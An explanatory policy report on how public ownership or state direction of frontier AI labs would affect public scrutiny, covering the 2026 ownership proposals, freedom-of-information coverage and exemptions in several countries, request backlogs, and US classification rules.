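# Transparency, classification and public scrutiny of state-owned AI projects

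## Ways a state can own or direct an AI project

Private companies build most of the world's strongest AI models, and much of what the public knows about the safety of those models comes from the companies themselves. In 2026 a US senator, the US president and several commentators proposed, for different reasons, that the government should own some or all of these companies. Some supporters expect public ownership to make the labs more transparent, since citizens can demand records from a government in ways that they cannot from a firm. But a government, unlike a firm, can also declare information secret by law. Whether public ownership of a frontier lab would show the public more or less depends largely on the form the ownership takes.

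A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab develops such models. A state-owned AI project is a department or laboratory that a government runs to develop AI, or an AI company that it owns fully or through a controlling stake. External safety scrutiny means that people who do not answer to a model's developer or owner examine the model's risks. A government testing institute is therefore external to a private lab, but not to a lab that the same government owns.

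Throughout this topic, freedom-of-information law conflicts with classification law. Freedom-of-information law lets anyone request records that public bodies hold, though these bodies can withhold records on listed grounds, called exemptions. When a government classifies information, it formally decides that only cleared people who need the information may see it, because disclosure would harm national security.

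### Five arrangements

In a government laboratory, the state employs the researchers and owns the machines. One AI example is Apertus, a Swiss language model. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier describe how Swiss public servants and university researchers built it on existing public supercomputers with appropriately licensed training data. They rate it far above the commercial models on transparency but concede that it does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance. Apertus is therefore weak evidence of how open a state would be about a model that its security services cared about.

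A wholly state-owned company has its own board and accounts, with the state as its only shareholder. The UK Ministry of Defence has owned all of AWE, the company that makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, since 2021. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched the AI company Humain in 2025 as one of its own companies. This structure puts a board between ministers and staff, and it can make it unclear whether the company's files are government records.

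At a contractor-run site, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, while a private operator employs the staff. For example, the US Department of Energy owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Triad National Security runs it. Sixteen of the department's 17 national laboratories work this way, and the department's AI programme, the Genesis Mission, draws on them. Anyone who proposes running frontier AI "like a national lab" is therefore probably proposing, even if unintentionally, that a contractor run it.

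When a state holds shares in a firm, the firm still has private managers and other private owners. The US government, for example, holds about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) gives foreign examples, including a £500 million British fund for domestic AI start-ups and China's government-backed venture funds, whose investments often give the state a say in certain decisions. The size of a stake is a poor guide to the influence it gives the state. Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street points out that the Trump administration used its "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a holding with special rights, to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. Still, a firm counts as a state-owned AI project in the sense defined above only if the state has a controlling stake.

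Finally, a state can direct a lab it does not own. In 2026 the US government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that officials believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards but gave no evidence or specifics, while Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. Outsiders could not tell who was right. Executive Order 14409, issued the same year, created a voluntary process for officials to test models before release. China goes further, using model registration, cybersecurity reviews, procurement and the allocation of computing power. With so many ways to direct labs, Beijing has little need to seize them.

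The Cairo Review article describes state control of AI as a continuum with ownership at the far end, and predicts that the United States will move along it in stages. The government would begin by demanding reports and evaluations, then set conditions on training and deployment, then bring the labs into classified work. It would seriously consider nationalisation only if those steps disappointed officials or a crisis occurred. The forecast is plausible. If the state directs a company without owning it, the government's reasons may be classified while the company's files remain private property. The public could then face the secrecy of a state programme without the rights it usually has when dealing with a public body.

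### The proposals of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in stock. Each company would have to issue the Treasury enough new shares to give it 50% of the company's equity, which would double the share count and halve every existing owner's portion. The Treasury would receive half of each class of share, so founders could not outvote it with a special class. It would also receive matching shares whenever the company issued more.

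The tax would fall on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or AI services. "AI services" covers developing, distributing or selling any model trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate its AI business from them. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual payout could give everyone in the country more than $1,000.

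For scrutiny, the fund's votes matter more than the dividend. A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, housed in the Treasury, would cast those votes and choose the fund's representatives on company boards. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists submitted by congressional leaders. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Besides the chair and vice-chair, the commission would have seats for labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. A section-by-section summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes the AI seat as one for "AI safety expertise". The bill requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI systems, so a former product executive could fill the seat after two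 years away from the industry.

With half the votes, the Commission could block any resolution that needs a majority, but could not pass one if all the other shareholders opposed it. Its board representatives would have to advance five goals, including public safety, and the bill protects them from liability if they do so at the expense of profit. The Commission may not vote its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct. This is a sensible antitrust rule, but it might also prevent the Commission from getting several labs to delay a risky release together.

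The bill's prospects are poor. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, lists one sponsor and shows that the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee the day it was introduced. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, and the Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge its constitutionality. If the bill does not pass, it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

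President Trump has pursued a smaller, voluntary arrangement. In early June he told reporters that he wanted Americans to have "a partnership in this revolution", which Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, compared with the senator's plan. By July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give the government 5% of its equity, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. When TIME asked Trump on 28 September whether he would nationalise the labs, he said no, but he said of taking shares, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in that company.

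A 5% holding would not make OpenAI a state-owned AI project, but it could still change the government's incentives. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* points out that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion is $60 billion, which gives the government a financial reason to help that company grow. Sanders and Schneier raise the same objection to the senator's much larger stake, arguing that the Norwegian state's dependence on its oil companies has held back climate policy. Neither source applies the point to disclosure, but it is relevant there too, because a government that owns shares loses money when a damaging safety finding becomes public.

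Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, prefer that governments build public models to compete with the private ones. By August they had also proposed, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic and split them if they fail financially. Research would continue in something like a national laboratory, and the data centres would operate like a public utility. They claim that democratic oversight could make the most important models "open, transparent and responsive" to the public.

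That claim needs more support than the proposal gives it. The proposal relies on Congress for oversight and cites the record of the national laboratories as reassurance. Yet those laboratories include Los Alamos and Livermore, which design nuclear weapons, and Congress oversees that work without the public learning much about it. The laboratories show that the state can run advanced research well, but they are mixed evidence on openness.

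In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman proposes nationalization without waiting for a market failure. He complains that most people "have no visibility into the labs" and so cannot tell whether the industry's warnings of catastrophe are sincere or fraudulent. When readers took the column for a bailout plan, he republished it as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), with a preface insisting that the owners should get nothing. He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

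The US government would face severe legal obstacles to taking over a private AI project. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act for a more modest purpose, requiring developers of powerful models to report safety-test results to officials. This did not change who owned the models or give the public a right to read the reports.

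### The case against nationalisation

Thierer's essay for R Street rejects state ownership of AI companies in every form, including small "partnerships". He argues that officials who co-own AI companies will choose which firms and technical approaches survive, and that firms will then compete for political favour instead of customers. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set US airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to help reform the board, concluded that the industry had captured it so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help consumers. Thierer also expects state ownership to weaken the United States against foreign rivals and to give officials influence over what AI models are allowed to output. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

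Most of this concerns control and is compatible with a state-owned lab being more transparent. His one point directly about scrutiny is an OECD finding that political interference in state-owned enterprises leads to unclear responsibility and a lack of accountability. If nobody can say whether a minister, a board or a manager decided to release a model, a document describing the decision is less useful. His U.S. Steel example also suggests a benefit of state control that he underplays, since a government that can use a special share to keep a plant open could presumably use one to hold back a dangerous model.

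Some on the left share the doubt about accountability. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) calls it close to "pure fantasy" to assume that state control will reflect the popular will, and argues that the people AI affects should have decision-making power. Another essay in the magazine, *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), argues that AI is built to cheapen labour and that changing its owner would not alter this. Thierer and the Jacobin writers agree on little else, but both deny that public ownership of a company amounts to public control of it. Nor does public ownership guarantee public knowledge.

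### What a route to scrutiny needs

Outsiders might learn about a state-owned model through a records request, an audit, a legislative hearing or a lawsuit. Each route works only if a record exists, an outsider has the right to see it and can understand it, and someone can publish the finding or act on it.

Information can be disclosed only if there is a record of it. If nobody tested whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, no disclosure law will produce the answer. State ownership could help because public bodies commonly have a legal duty to keep records, although officials who expect disclosure requests may write less down.

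The right to see a record may belong to everyone, or only to an auditor or a committee. In the Fable 5 dispute, the government presumably had records about the suspected weakness, and the public had no right to see them.

Understanding a report on an AI model takes both expertise and context. A report that a model "passed" a test for dangerous capabilities means little without the questions, the scoring rule and a description of how hard the testers tried to get the model to show those capabilities. An auditor who is expert in procurement may not notice that a test was too easy, and even a specialist may need to run the model to find out.

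Access to secret test results makes the public safer only if the person who sees them can publish them or act on them. A legislator with a security clearance might read every result and still be unable to tell voters about them, whereas a regulator with the power to halt a release can act on a finding that stays secret.

The disclosure clause in S. 4825 would open the Commission's work to only partial public scrutiny. The Commission would have to publish every vote it casts, at least quarterly and in machine-readable form, so anyone could read the record and write about it. But the record would show only the matter and the vote, not the test results that might explain them. An annual report on the Commission's work inside company boardrooms could reveal more, but it would be allowed to omit "material nonpublic information", meaning facts that would matter to investors and that the company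 has not released. An unpublished finding that a model is dangerous could well qualify. A drafting flaw also means that the report would cover nobody if the bill is read literally. The report is to cover each commissioner who sits on an AI company's board, but another clause bars commissioners from sitting on those boards.

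## When freedom-of-information law reaches a state-owned company

Someone who wanted the test results behind one of the Commission's votes would have to request them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a 1966 US federal law that does not require requesters to give a reason. The request would succeed only if the Act covered the body that received it, that body held the record, no exemption applied, and the answer arrived in time to be useful. When a government buys shares in a company, that alone does not meet any of these conditions.

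### Which bodies the US Act covers

FOIA applies to "agencies". Section 552(f) of title 5 of the US Code, reproduced in FOIA Wiki's *Entities Subject to FOIA*, defines these to include civilian and military departments, independent regulators, other executive-branch bodies, and two kinds of company, the "Government corporation" and the "Government controlled corporation". The definition leaves out Congress and the courts. Elsewhere, title 5 defines a government corporation as one that the United States owns or controls, and excludes corporations that the United States owns from the term "government controlled corporation". Neither provision specifies how much control is enough.

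Freedom-of-information law applies most clearly to wholly owned bodies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, and the Postal Service both answer FOIA requests. But section 410 of title 39 gives the Postal Service an unusual privilege that lets it withhold commercial information a well-run business would keep to itself, even if the Postal Service produced that information.

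The leading case on partial control began when James Rocap, a law student who wanted to study the mortgage company Freddie Mac, found that it did not consider itself subject to FOIA. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for him in *James Rocap v. Victor H. Indiek and Federal Home Loan Mortgage Corporation*. Judge Tamm (1976), writing for the court, relied on a combination of facts: Freddie Mac had a federal charter and a board of presidential appointees, the government closely supervised its business, and it had to submit to federal audits. None of these would have been enough alone. National banks, for instance, have federal charters, but FOIA does not cover them.

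Freddie Mac also argued that it already published plenty of material and that compliance would be expensive. Tamm answered that Congress had rejected voluntary disclosure as a substitute for an enforceable right. By that reasoning, a state-owned lab could not avoid FOIA by pointing to its system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's capabilities, safety tests and known faults.

A company can lose FOIA coverage when control of it changes. Fannie Mae, the other large mortgage company, began as part of a government department, and Rodriguez notes that it left FOIA's reach when Congress moved it to private control in 1968. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Freddie Mac's coverage ended in 1989. In 2008, when both companies were failing, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) became their conservator and took on all the powers of their shareholders and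 boards. By 2011 the government had also bought more than $150 billion of special stock in them. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and FOIA* concluded that year that neither company appeared to be directly subject to the Act.

Representative Jason Chaffetz introduced a bill to change this, but it never became law. FHFA's acting director, Edward DeMarco, testified that FOIA exists to show citizens what their government is doing, and that opening a private company's files would not do this. He also warned of high costs. David John of the Heritage Foundation replied that disclosure would help people understand how the two companies had failed and help their replacements avoid the same errors. The cost argument looks weak for a company of this size, since FHFA spent only $200,000 processing its own requests in fiscal 2010. DeMarco's argument about purpose is harder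 to dismiss, but it is weaker if the government uses its powers to steer the company, because a decision to release a model would then be partly the government's.

Congress has sometimes decided by statute whether FOIA applies to a particular organization. When it created the passenger railway Amtrak, it specified that Amtrak would not be a government agency. It nevertheless placed Amtrak under FOIA in 1972, and the Senate Commerce Committee's reason was that taxpayers were paying for it. Since 1997, FOIA has applied to Amtrak only in years when it receives a federal subsidy, which so far has been every year. A guide from the House Oversight Democrats lists Amtrak as the only private company that FOIA covers. Congress has also exempted FirstNet, the authority responsible for a national emergency-communications network, according to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA.

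In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that private researchers who accept federal grants do not become an agency subject to FOIA unless the government supervises them almost day to day. In 1998, a federal court in California applied similar reasoning to a privately owned laboratory that had developed conferencing software licensed to the Energy Department. A frontier AI lab that depends on government contracts would probably be treated the same way.

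Whether FOIA covers a project also depends on where it sits within the government. Courts treat White House offices as agencies only if they have substantial authority of their own. The Office of Science and Technology Policy therefore has to answer requests, but the National Security Council does not, because its function is to advise and assist the president. If the president put a small National Security Council team in charge of a national AI project, the public could not request that team's files under FOIA, but could still request files from the departments that carried out the work.

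### Whether the body holds the record

An agency has to disclose only "agency records". In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court set two requirements: the agency must have created or obtained the record, and it must control the record when the request arrives. To judge control, the appeals court in Washington considers four things:

- whether the record's creator meant to keep or give up control of it
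- whether the agency can use and dispose of it freely
- how far agency staff have read or relied on it
- how far the agency has absorbed it into its own files

In 2009 the campaign group Judicial Watch asked FHFA for records of the mortgage companies' political donations. As conservator, FHFA had legal title to the records and could do almost anything with them, but nobody there had read them. In 2011 Judge Griffith and his colleagues held that they were not agency records. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court reasoned that people could learn nothing about how the agency made decisions from a document it had neither created nor consulted.

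When a government controls an AI lab, the lab's report on a dangerous capability may well become an agency record under this rule if an official reads it before approving a release. If the official decides not to read it, the report probably remains a private document. Officials who want to avoid disclosure therefore have a legal reason not to look at safety evidence, when a safety regime should encourage them to look at it.

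*Forsham* produced a similar result for grants. The government was entitled to obtain the data that the researchers had generated, but because it had not done so, FOIA did not cover them. Under a later federal rule, however, an agency that relies on published, grant-funded findings in an action with the force of law must obtain the underlying research data when someone requests them. The rule would help with a federally funded study of AI misuse that an agency used to write a regulation, but not with tests that a company paid for itself.

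Contractor-run national laboratories are more open than this might suggest, because their contracts usually specify who owns the records. The Energy Department's standard clause, *Access to and ownership of records* (2024), makes all records that a contractor acquires or generates in its work government property, apart from a list of exceptions. A department rule then makes those records available to the public even when the contractor holds them, unless a FOIA exemption applies. However, the department releases information with commercial value only if the government itself has a copy, and a lab building a valuable model could claim that much of its technical work has such value.

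FOIA gives access to records, and a model may not count as one. In the California case, the court held that the conferencing software was not a record, partly because it showed nothing about the agency's structure or decisions. Another court reached the opposite conclusion about a program built so closely around one government database that its design reflected the agency's study. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, do not clearly fall under either ruling. Even a successful requester would probably receive documents about the model but no chance to test it.

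### Publicly owned companies in other countries

Other countries draw the line in different places, and some of them exclude companies that the US Act would reach.

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lists many public bodies by name and also covers any company that the public sector wholly owns. AWE, the nuclear-warhead company, falls under the Act for that reason, although the national-security exemption shields much of its work. A company with even one private shareholder falls outside this test. For example, the state owned most of Royal Bank of Scotland for more than a decade after rescuing it in 2008, but the bank never became subject to the Act.

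The UK Parliament can also leave a public body off the list, as it did in 2022 when it created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research and runs an AI safety programme called Safeguarded AI. Ministers argued that requests would burden a small agency meant to move quickly. This is not very convincing, since the American agency on which ARIA was modelled, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, has operated under FOIA for decades. People can still ask ARIA's sponsoring department for records that the department holds. But a government could easily exempt a new AI laboratory in the same way, just by leaving it off the list.

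Canada's Access to Information Act covers Crown corporations that the federal government wholly owns and their wholly owned subsidiaries, with special arrangements for some of them. For Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a nuclear technology company, the Act covers only information about general administration and the operation of regulated nuclear facilities. This division would be an interesting model for AI because it protects research while leaving the running of hazardous facilities open to requests. It would be harder to apply to a frontier AI lab, where a single test report may describe both the research and the hazard.

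Norway sets a lower ownership threshold, covering companies in which public bodies hold more than half the votes or can choose more than half the board. But its law excludes companies that mainly compete directly with private firms on the same terms. The oil company Equinor is therefore exempt, although the state owns about two-thirds of it. A state-controlled lab that sold access to its models would have a strong claim to the same exemption.

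Sweden has protected public access to official documents since 1766, yet it is restrictive about state-owned companies. Its access rules cover companies that municipalities and regions control, but companies owned by the national government are covered only if an annex to the secrecy law lists them. Vattenfall, an energy company wholly owned by the state, is not subject to requests. Swedish state companies do publish financial and sustainability reports under the government's ownership policy, but they write these reports themselves.

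| Country | Which companies the law covers | A wholly state-owned AI lab | A lab in which the state holds exactly half the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Companies the government owns or controls | Covered, unless Congress exempts it | Probably not covered |
| United Kingdom | Companies wholly in public ownership | Covered | Not covered |
| Canada | Wholly owned Crown corporations and their wholly owned subsidiaries | Covered, possibly with carve-outs | Not covered |
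| Norway | Companies with a public majority, unless they mainly compete with private firms | Covered only if it does not mainly compete | Not covered, unless the state chooses most of the board |
| Sweden | State companies that the secrecy law lists | Not covered unless listed | Not covered unless listed |

The last column matters because S. 4825, the bill that would create the Commission, gives the Treasury exactly 50%. A slightly larger stake would meet Norway's ownership test, though probably not its competition test. The British and Canadian tests require full ownership.

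### Exemptions other than national security

A body that is covered by the law and has the requested record can still withhold all or part of it. The exemption for classified information is the most powerful, but three others could let a commercial AI lab withhold much of what a safety researcher would want.

FOIA's Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person. For decades, courts usually required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, at least when the government had compelled a company to provide the information. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper requested data on how much food-stamp money individual shops received. The Court held that information is confidential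 at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. It did not decide whether the promise is necessary.

A lab that had never published its full test results could easily meet this standard. It would not have to show how a competitor could profit from learning that its model had failed a biology test. But a lab that regularly publishes certain scores in its system cards cannot plausibly claim the exemption for them, because it does not keep them private. What labs publish now may therefore affect what the public can later obtain from a government agency.

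Congress narrowed most of the exemptions in 2016. The Department of Justice explains that agencies may now withhold information only if they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that, under Exemption 4, the harm must be to the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information. The ruling restored part of the harm requirement that *Argus Leader* had removed.

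Exemption 4 has a gap that favours openness under full public ownership. It covers information obtained "from a person", and courts do not count the federal government as a person for this purpose. The exemption would therefore not cover the results of a government laboratory's tests of its own model. A wholly owned AI company would face the same problem and would have good reason to ask Congress for the privilege the Postal Service has. If Congress agreed, the company could keep its test results as private as a commercial competitor does.

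Exemption 5 protects internal discussion, including drafts and advice that come before a decision. Purely factual material usually falls outside it if the agency can separate the facts from the advice. This is difficult in safety research because a draft evaluation mixes the two. In *US Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court let two agencies withhold draft opinions finding that a proposed rule on power-plant cooling systems would endanger protected species. The Environmental Protection Agency had since changed the proposal, and the final opinions found no such danger. Something similar could happen at a state-owned lab if evaluators draft a report concluding that a model is dangerous, the developers add safeguards, and the final report clears it. The public might see only the final report, and could not judge whether the safeguards solved the problem or merely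 made the test easier to pass.

FOIA's Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold records that other statutes make confidential. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to obtain safety-test results from AI developers, has a confidentiality clause, and so does export-control law. A 2026 decision summarised by FOIA Advisor let the Commerce Department's export-control bureau use the export-control clause to withhold proposals for adding foreign companies to a restrictions list. At the state level, California exempts the safety reports that companies file under its SB 53 from public-records requests.

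FOIA has no general exemption for information just because it is dangerous. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy invoked Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules, to withhold maps and data about explosives stored at a base in Washington state. The Supreme Court rejected that reading and noted that the government could classify sensitive material instead. Officials would face the same choice with a report describing exactly how testers got a model to help with a pathogen. Some of those details should stay secret, but because FOIA has no narrower exemption for them, officials would be tempted to classify the report, which can easily keep its conclusions secret too.

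Few courts have yet applied these rules to documents about AI models. In one recent dispute, the tax publisher Tax Analysts requested the Internal Revenue Service's "data cards" for its models, and the agency argued that an exemption for law-enforcement techniques protected much of their content. The Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview* reports that on 14 October 2026 a federal judge granted the agency's motion for summary judgment in part and denied it in part. The ruling suggests that agencies cannot expect courts to treat model documentation as entirely exempt.

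### How long an answer takes

US agencies normally have 20 working days to decide on a request, and may take 10 more in unusual circumstances or longer for complicated searches. If the agency refuses, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency, and can sue if the appeal fails. A requester can also sue when the agency misses its deadline.

Agencies often miss the deadline. According to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), they received a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year and ended it with 339,671 overdue, 27% more than a year earlier. The number of full-time FOIA staff fell from about 5,600 to 4,800. Simple requests took 49 days on average. A request for AI test results would almost certainly count as complex, and about a quarter of complex requests took more than 100 days. The backlog of appeals more than doubled, and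 appeals took an average of 94 days across agencies and 195 at the Defense Department.

The departments most likely to hold frontier AI records have all lost FOIA staff. *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report*, from the Office of Government Information Services, gives figures for each:

| Department | Change in full-time FOIA staff, 2024–25 | Overdue requests, end of fiscal 2024 | Overdue requests, end of fiscal 2025 |
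|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | −26% | 1,410 | 1,968 |
| Energy | −12% | 1,629 | 2,277 |
| Defense | −1% | 21,436 | 30,476 |
| Treasury | −39% | 2,791 | 2,781 |

S. 4825 would put the Commission in the Treasury. According to OGIS figures, the Treasury kept its FOIA backlog steady despite losing more than a third of its FOIA staff, but it would have little spare capacity for difficult requests about AI companies.

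A backlog can also shrink without anyone receiving an answer. Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the Energy Department moved to close requests made before October 2024 unless the requesters emailed to say they were still interested.

Nationally, when agencies reviewed records for possible exemptions, they released everything in 19% of cases and at least something in 94%. The 94% figure is almost no guide to the chances of a request for a model's test results, because such a request would be very unlike the typical one. The Department of Homeland Security alone received 60% of all requests, and two privacy exemptions made up 61% of the exemptions cited across the government. Exemption 4, which covers commercial records, accounted for less than 1% because few people ask for those records,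 so its small share doesn't mean that agencies seldom withhold them.

Organisations with lawyers can try to speed up their requests. On 7 August 2026, the day it published an essay called *Autocratic Capture Comes for AI*, the advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026) sent requests to the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and two White House offices. It asked for expedited processing and had gone to court by 1 September. Most individuals could not afford to go to court. Leading labs replace their models every few months, so a request that goes through an appeal and a lawsuit may produce a report on a model that few people still use. That report could still show whether the lab had ignored a warning, but it would come too late to influence the model's release.

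### One request, three owners

Suppose a biosecurity researcher asks for the final reports on whether a lab's newest model could help a novice make a biological weapon. She also asks for the test questions, the scoring rules and a description of how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. As in Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), she asks the agency to release any part it can separate from exempt material and to give a legal reason for each part it withholds.

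If a US government laboratory built and tested the model, FOIA covers the request. The reports are agency records, and under the Energy Department's rules they normally would be even if a contractor ran the site, with an exception for commercially valuable information. The laboratory could not use Exemption 4 for the government's own tests, though it could withhold drafts and internal advice. Its strongest reason to refuse would be national security. If officials had properly classified the reports, the researcher might receive heavily redacted pages or nothing. Otherwise, she would have a good chance of getting the conclusions and perhaps the scoring rules. Even a redacted report might reveal that testing took place only days before release.

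The position changes when the government laboratory is testing someone else's model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security weaknesses in their systems, according to NIST (2025). The Center has to answer FOIA requests, but Exemption 4 could protect technical details the companies supplied in confidence, and the Center's own findings might be hard to separate from those details.

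A company that the US government wholly owned would also have to answer the researcher, and its files would be its own agency records, so she would not need to prove that an official in Washington had read them. The result would depend on the law that created the company. Under the ordinary exemptions, its position would be similar to the government laboratory's. With a secrecy clause like the Postal Service's, it could argue that no sensible business would publish a list of its product's most dangerous abilities. In Britain, a company claiming the equivalent exemption for commercial interests would have to weigh the harm to its business against the public interest in disclosure, and the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, could overrule it. The researcher would therefore have a better argument there than in the United States, where Exemption 4 requires no such balancing.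 In Sweden, she would have no right to an answer unless the law listed the company.

The third lab is half owned under S. 4825. The U.S. Senate bill does not mention FOIA, require AI companies to keep or release safety records, or declare those companies to be agencies. The researcher would therefore have to argue that the lab had become a government-controlled corporation. Congress intended that term to include companies created after 1974, and the Commission's representatives on the lab's board would have a legal duty to promote public safety. But the lab would still have a state charter, private managers and private employees. The government could block shareholder votes but not win them alone, and it would not supervise daily work. The researcher would probably lose under the facts that decided *Rocap*.

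The researcher could ask the Commission instead. As part of the Treasury, it would be subject to FOIA without any special provision, and its internal memos would be agency records. The lab's test reports would probably qualify only if the Commission had obtained them and its staff had used them, for example to decide how to vote. Even then, the lab could ask the Treasury to withhold them under Exemption 4, and the Commission could withhold its own analysis under Exemption 5. If she sued, she might obtain an index of the withheld documents, from which she would at least learn that the Commission had seen test results before it voted.

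The bill's other reporting duty would not help her. Large businesses that buy AI services, computing hardware or robotics would have to report the purchases to the Internal Revenue Service, but those reports would be tax returns, which federal law keeps confidential. Sanders's office promised that the bill would give the public control over the future of AI, but the bill would give the public a right to see some of the Commission's papers and no clear right to see the lab's. The Commission could narrow even that right by having its board representatives report test results orally instead of in writing.

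## How state ownership widens the power to classify AI research

A government that owned an AI lab could also keep the lab's files from the public by classifying them. FOIA's Exemption 1 lets an agency withhold records that officials have properly classified under a presidential order, and judges seldom overrule officials about what would harm national security. The government cannot classify most frontier AI research today because private companies own it.

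### The ownership test

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for almost all classified US information apart from nuclear secrets. Officials may classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had someone else produce it, or controls it. If a private lab discovers a better training method with its own staff and money, officials cannot classify the method, and the lab can publish it, sell it or keep it private.

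President Carter's 1978 order was more explicit. It barred officials from classifying the results of private research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in them, unless the research drew on classified information. Obama's order omits that rule, but its ownership test has much the same effect. After nationalisation, the government would own the lab's old files as well as its new ones, so officials could classify unpublished safety research that the staff had finished years before the takeover.

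The government can already classify some work connected with private labs. Research under a government contract counts as produced for the government. If a contractor or grant-holder produces something that seems to need classification, they must protect it while an agency decides, which should take no more than 30 days. The government also owns the tests it writes, such as the classified benchmarks for advanced models described in *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* (Mullick, 2026).

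The order is still in force. In August 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, cited it as the source of the current rules in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). National Security Council staff began an overhaul in 2022, but it produced no new policies, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The ownership test appears unchanged. A president could rewrite the order without asking Congress, though a new order alone probably could not stop a private company from publishing its own work.

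### How officials classify a record

Only the president, the vice-president and officials with written authority can decide that a new piece of information is secret. In fiscal 2024, agencies reported to ISOO 1,661 delegations of this authority, 694 of them at the Top Secret level. Far more people classify "derivatively". Anyone with a security clearance who quotes or summarises classified material, or writes about a subject that an official guide lists as secret, must mark the new document to match.

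Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the last government-wide count, for 2017, was 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) stopped publishing the data because they were so poor. The ratio of more than 800 to one still gives some idea of how the system would work inside a lab. One official might decide that test results on hacking ability are secret, and every engineer who wrote about those results would have to follow that decision.

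The subject must fall into one of eight categories. Some are narrow, such as military plans and intelligence sources. Others would easily cover a frontier model, including scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems relating to it, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. Almost any test for dangerous abilities measures a system's capabilities. Officials may not classify basic research unless it clearly relates to national security, but a developer's safety tests are rarely basic research.

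The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Information is Confidential if the expected damage is ordinary, Secret if it is serious, and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave". An official with significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and must choose the lower level if the doubt is about which level to use. The order gives nobody a right to enforce these rules in court. A FOIA requester can ask a judge to check a classification, but the judge will usually defer to the agency.

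Each classified record needs a date or event on which its secrecy ends. The default is ten years, and the usual maximum is 25. After 25 years, records of permanent historical value open automatically, but agencies can exempt some of them, including any that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Even the default is a long time in AI. A record classified for ten years in December 2016 would be opening only now, and it would predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

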